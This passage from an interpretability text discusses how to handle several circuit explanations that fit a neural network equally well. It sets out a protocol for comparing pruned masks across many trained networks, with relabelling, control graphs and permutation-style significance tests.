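A pragmatic reply is that if an explanation predicts what the network does and lets people control it, it may not matter that others do so equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers state their goals. The goal matters because, in the network with units A and B, a circuit with only one of them predicts normal behaviour perfectly but wrongly predicts the effects of interventions on the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that, when the evidence cannot separate several explanations, researchers report the whole set, as in "either A or B is enough". The set is more informative than a single circuit and is still useful to someone who only wants to predict the output.

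Others may want criteria strict enough to leave only one answer. Méloux and colleagues doubt the obvious criterion, choosing the sparsest circuit, because it could dismiss a completely different explanation for having one extra unit. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify each omission with an experiment. That worked for A and B because we knew which units to force on. In a large network, finding the right interventions is an open problem. Méloux and colleagues also say that no criterion may be enough, and they draw a comparison with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions from different starting points. Neural networks are more hopeful in one respect, because researchers can intervene on any part of them.

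One can also prune many networks and report only what recurs. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* did something similar with models of how the worm *C. elegans* moves. The best model used a particular electrical connection to fine-tune its movement, but 96% of the models performed well without it, so someone who had studied only the best model might have given that connection a prominent role. The core circuit that recurred across models came in two forms, and the study found all the key components of one form together in three places in the hermaphrodite's actual wiring.

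Trained recurrent networks also share some features and differ in others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of units that produced one rhythm was largely independent of the other groups across training runs, while the relations among the groups for three other rhythms varied from run to run.

### A protocol for comparing many pruned networks

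A study of what recurs could proceed as follows. The numbers suit networks of about 100 units.

1. Choose the performance standard, test trials, pruning method and replacement for removed signals before pruning anything. Include some trials that are longer than those used in training.
2. Train 50 networks from different random seeds to the same error.
3. Prune each network ten times without retraining, varying the order of deletion or the random draw.
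4. Test every mask on new trials and report how many fail.
5. Compare masks from the same network directly.
6. Compare masks from different networks after relabelling their units to give the best match.
7. Run the same comparisons on control graphs.
8. Search for recurring features in 25 of the networks, check them in the other 25, and then delete them from the full networks.

Fifty seeds are useful because small samples give imprecise estimates of how often a loop recurs across networks. If a loop appears in all of five networks, its true frequency could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it appears in all of 50, the lower limit is 94%. Small samples are also more likely to miss rare solutions. If training reaches a solution one time in ten, a study of five networks has a 59% chance of missing it, compared with 0.5% for a study of 50.

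Repeated pruning matters because a single run can stop too early, as it did in the six-component toy circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that the same can happen in infinitely many networks. With noise-prune, repetition also helps distinguish connections that survive consistently from those that survive by chance.

Masks of the same network apply to the same units, so one can measure their overlap as the number of connections kept by both masks divided by the number kept by at least one. Mahdavi and colleagues use this measure for sets of neurons. Two masks that each keep 500 of 10,000 connections and share 250 have an overlap of 0.33. Random masks of that size would share about 25, for an overlap of 0.03.

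Unit 7 in one network has no special relation to unit 7 in another, so the comparison should try different numberings of the units, keeping input and output units fixed if they have set roles. A computer can check all 3.6 million numberings of ten interchangeable units, but a hundred units need an approximate search from several starting points. Searching for the best match inflates the overlap. For example, any two masks that each contain a single connection, joining two different units, match perfectly after relabelling. The control graphs must therefore go through the same search.

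Three controls answer different questions:

- **Random graphs with the same in-degrees and out-degrees** show whether the masks agree about more than the presence of hubs.
- **Masks from untrained networks, or from trained ones with shuffled weights,** show whether the agreement comes from training or from the pruning method.
- **Random removal of the same number of connections,** with the same rescaling if the method uses any, shows whether the choice of connections matters at all.

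The last control can show that an apparent discovery is spurious. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a different model of the fly's nerve cord, with 2,488 neurons and no inhibition. It lost 0.490 of its motor response when they removed 276 neurons chosen by careful search and 0.502 when they removed 276 at random, so there was no special circuit to find.

One can test a comparison for significance by creating B complete sets of control masks and counting the number of sets, k, whose masks agree with each other at least as well as the real masks do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 control sets and 0.01 with 99. Each set should contain as many networks as the real study. Fifty networks form 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so treating them as separate observations would greatly exaggerate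 the evidence.

The report should give the share of networks, and the share of controls, that contain each feature. For tanh networks, comparing the signs of whole loops is safer than comparing those of single connections, because reversing a unit's sign doesn't change the product of the signs around a loop. If the masks fall into distinct groups, the report should describe each group, because the average mask may not resemble any actual network. Distinct groups would not be surprising, since the Minimal Solvers for AND showed that several wirings can compute the same function even when each is trained from scratch.

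Finally, repeating the study with a different training penalty or network size would help separate features the task requires from those that one training method tends to produce. The basic study involves 500 prunings before any controls, which is manageable with magnitude pruning but would take a great deal of computation with geometric pruning.
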